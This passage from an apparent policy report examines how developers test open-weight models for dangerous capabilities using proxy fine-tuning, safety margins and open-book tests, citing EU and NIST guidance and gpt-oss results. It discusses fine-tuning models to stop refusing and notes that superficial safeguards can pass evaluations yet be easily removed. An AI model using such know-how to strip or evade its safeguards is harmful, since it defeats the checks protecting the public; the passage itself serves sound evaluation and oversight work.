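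In the example of 100 questions, the proxy gap was 35 points and the threshold was 60. To leave a margin that covers the gap, the developer would have to treat any score of 25 or more as dangerous. But the base model already scored 25, so this margin would rule out almost every model worth testing. The developer also couldn't know that the margin should be 35 points without the real data.

A margin is more practical when a cleared team has already supplied the facts, because it then needs to cover only sampling error and the skill that the proxy data didn't teach. Suppose proxy training raises another model's open-book score from 30 to 50. If the transfer ratio for skill is 0.88, the estimated ceiling is 30 + 20 / 0.88, or about 53. The margin for missing skill is only about 3 points, though sampling error on 100 questions could add about 10 more.

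A margin is easy to calculate, but it can delay or block a harmless model. Testers can sometimes reduce the margin by giving themselves an advantage. When a team testing safeguards has fewer resources than the attackers it represents, NIST suggests making its task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or splitting the task into parts. By extension, a cleared team could give the model more facts than an attacker is likely to have. If the model still failed, the developer would have better evidence than any margin.

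### What official guidance covers

The safety chapter of the EU code applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects those companies to test their models.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to match the abilities of misusers and lists techniques they can use, including fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding, tools and extra computing while the model answers. The list doesn't include an attacker's private data, so a developer could argue that it had matched an attacker's methods without having the attacker's facts. The code also requires results that are valid outside the test, which a developer can support by documenting how the test differs from the real world. This documentation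 could record missing facts, but the code's definition doesn't mention them.

Combining facts and skill in one score could also affect which models have to be tested. The code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is at least as safe as a reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher than the reference model on a set of light benchmarks, with a margin for measurement error and for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model. Suppose a new model has more skill than the reference model but fewer facts, because its developer filtered the training text more heavily. Both might score 45 on closed-book benchmarks, even though the new model would be more dangerous if used by someone who had the facts. The code also rules out the exemption if the developer knows of a difference that could materially increase the risk, but a developer that had never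 run an open-book test might not know about the difference in skill.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft US guide to voluntary practices, recommends fine-tuning as one way to maximise a model's score. It also recommends that developers, when interpreting the result, allow for attackers who could put in more effort or resources than the testers did. NIST lists fine-tuning on private datasets among the abilities to consider when assessing an attacker, which comes close to the problem of restricted facts.

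The guide sorts test tasks into five kinds by their relationship to the dangerous task. A task may closely match the dangerous one, be a safe proxy for it, form one part of it, require similar capabilities or be easier. NIST would use evidence from distantly related tasks only where a large error is acceptable. The categories apply to test tasks, so testers would have to extend them to training data themselves.

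NIST defines a safe proxy as a task made safer without changing the capabilities needed for the dangerous version. Replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one may preserve the skill but change the facts, so whether the harmless task qualifies depends on whether "capabilities" includes knowledge. NIST's guide separates facts from skill more clearly in its advice on writing questions, which favours open-ended questions that test the use of new knowledge and the ability to find errors, as well as recall. It also suggests giving models tools that retrieve reference material, which makes a test partly open-book.

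Government agencies could supply the restricted facts. NIST proposes that developers contribute their understanding of the model and agencies contribute sensitive information about threats. It cites pilot studies by the American and British AI safety institutes, in which models did better at analysing DNA and protein sequences when they had programming tools and specialist software. These studies don't show what a model could do with restricted facts.

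### What developers have reported

In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing in every experiment, so readers can separate willingness to answer from the effects of further training. They also reported results without the web browser, which help show how much a model depends on information it can look up. However, their headline scores don't separate missing facts from missing skill.

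When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before its release. They found no standard procedure for such tests. Results can depend on the training settings, and researchers use different measures of an attacker's effort, such as training steps, computing or amount of text. Without common tests, they warn, developers may adopt superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations but are easy to remove.

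### What a test report should disclose

To judge a proxy test, a reader needs at least the following information:

- Separate scores for fact items and skill items, before and after training. This is an inference from the way a single transfer ratio can hide a complete lack of facts.
- The score of a format-matched baseline, with refusals counted separately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues published the idea of equal practice, though for a different purpose. Wallace and colleagues provide a precedent for reporting a version that doesn't refuse.
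- The distance between the training field and the target field. NIST suggests that developers explain how each test task relates to the real one, and applying this to training data is an inference. The report should list the methods and facts that the two fields share, because Goudarzi and colleagues found that similar wording was a poor guide to what would transfer.
- An open-book result, with a description of who chose the facts and whether every question came with the same sheet. This is an inference from the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues and Li and colleagues.
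- What the testers lacked compared with the attackers they had in mind, including data, and how large a margin they left for it. NIST recommends allowing for differences in effort and resources, and naming the missing facts as a separate item is an inference.

Some of these results may be too sensitive to publish, because an attacker would learn from a large difference between the open-book and closed-book scores that the facts are the main obstacle. NIST suggests sharing sensitive findings with a limited group. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for the EU's AI Office, which can request them. Any summary they publish under the Code may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards. A developer could therefore give the AI Office the full scores and tell the public only whether the model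 stayed below the threshold when it had the facts.
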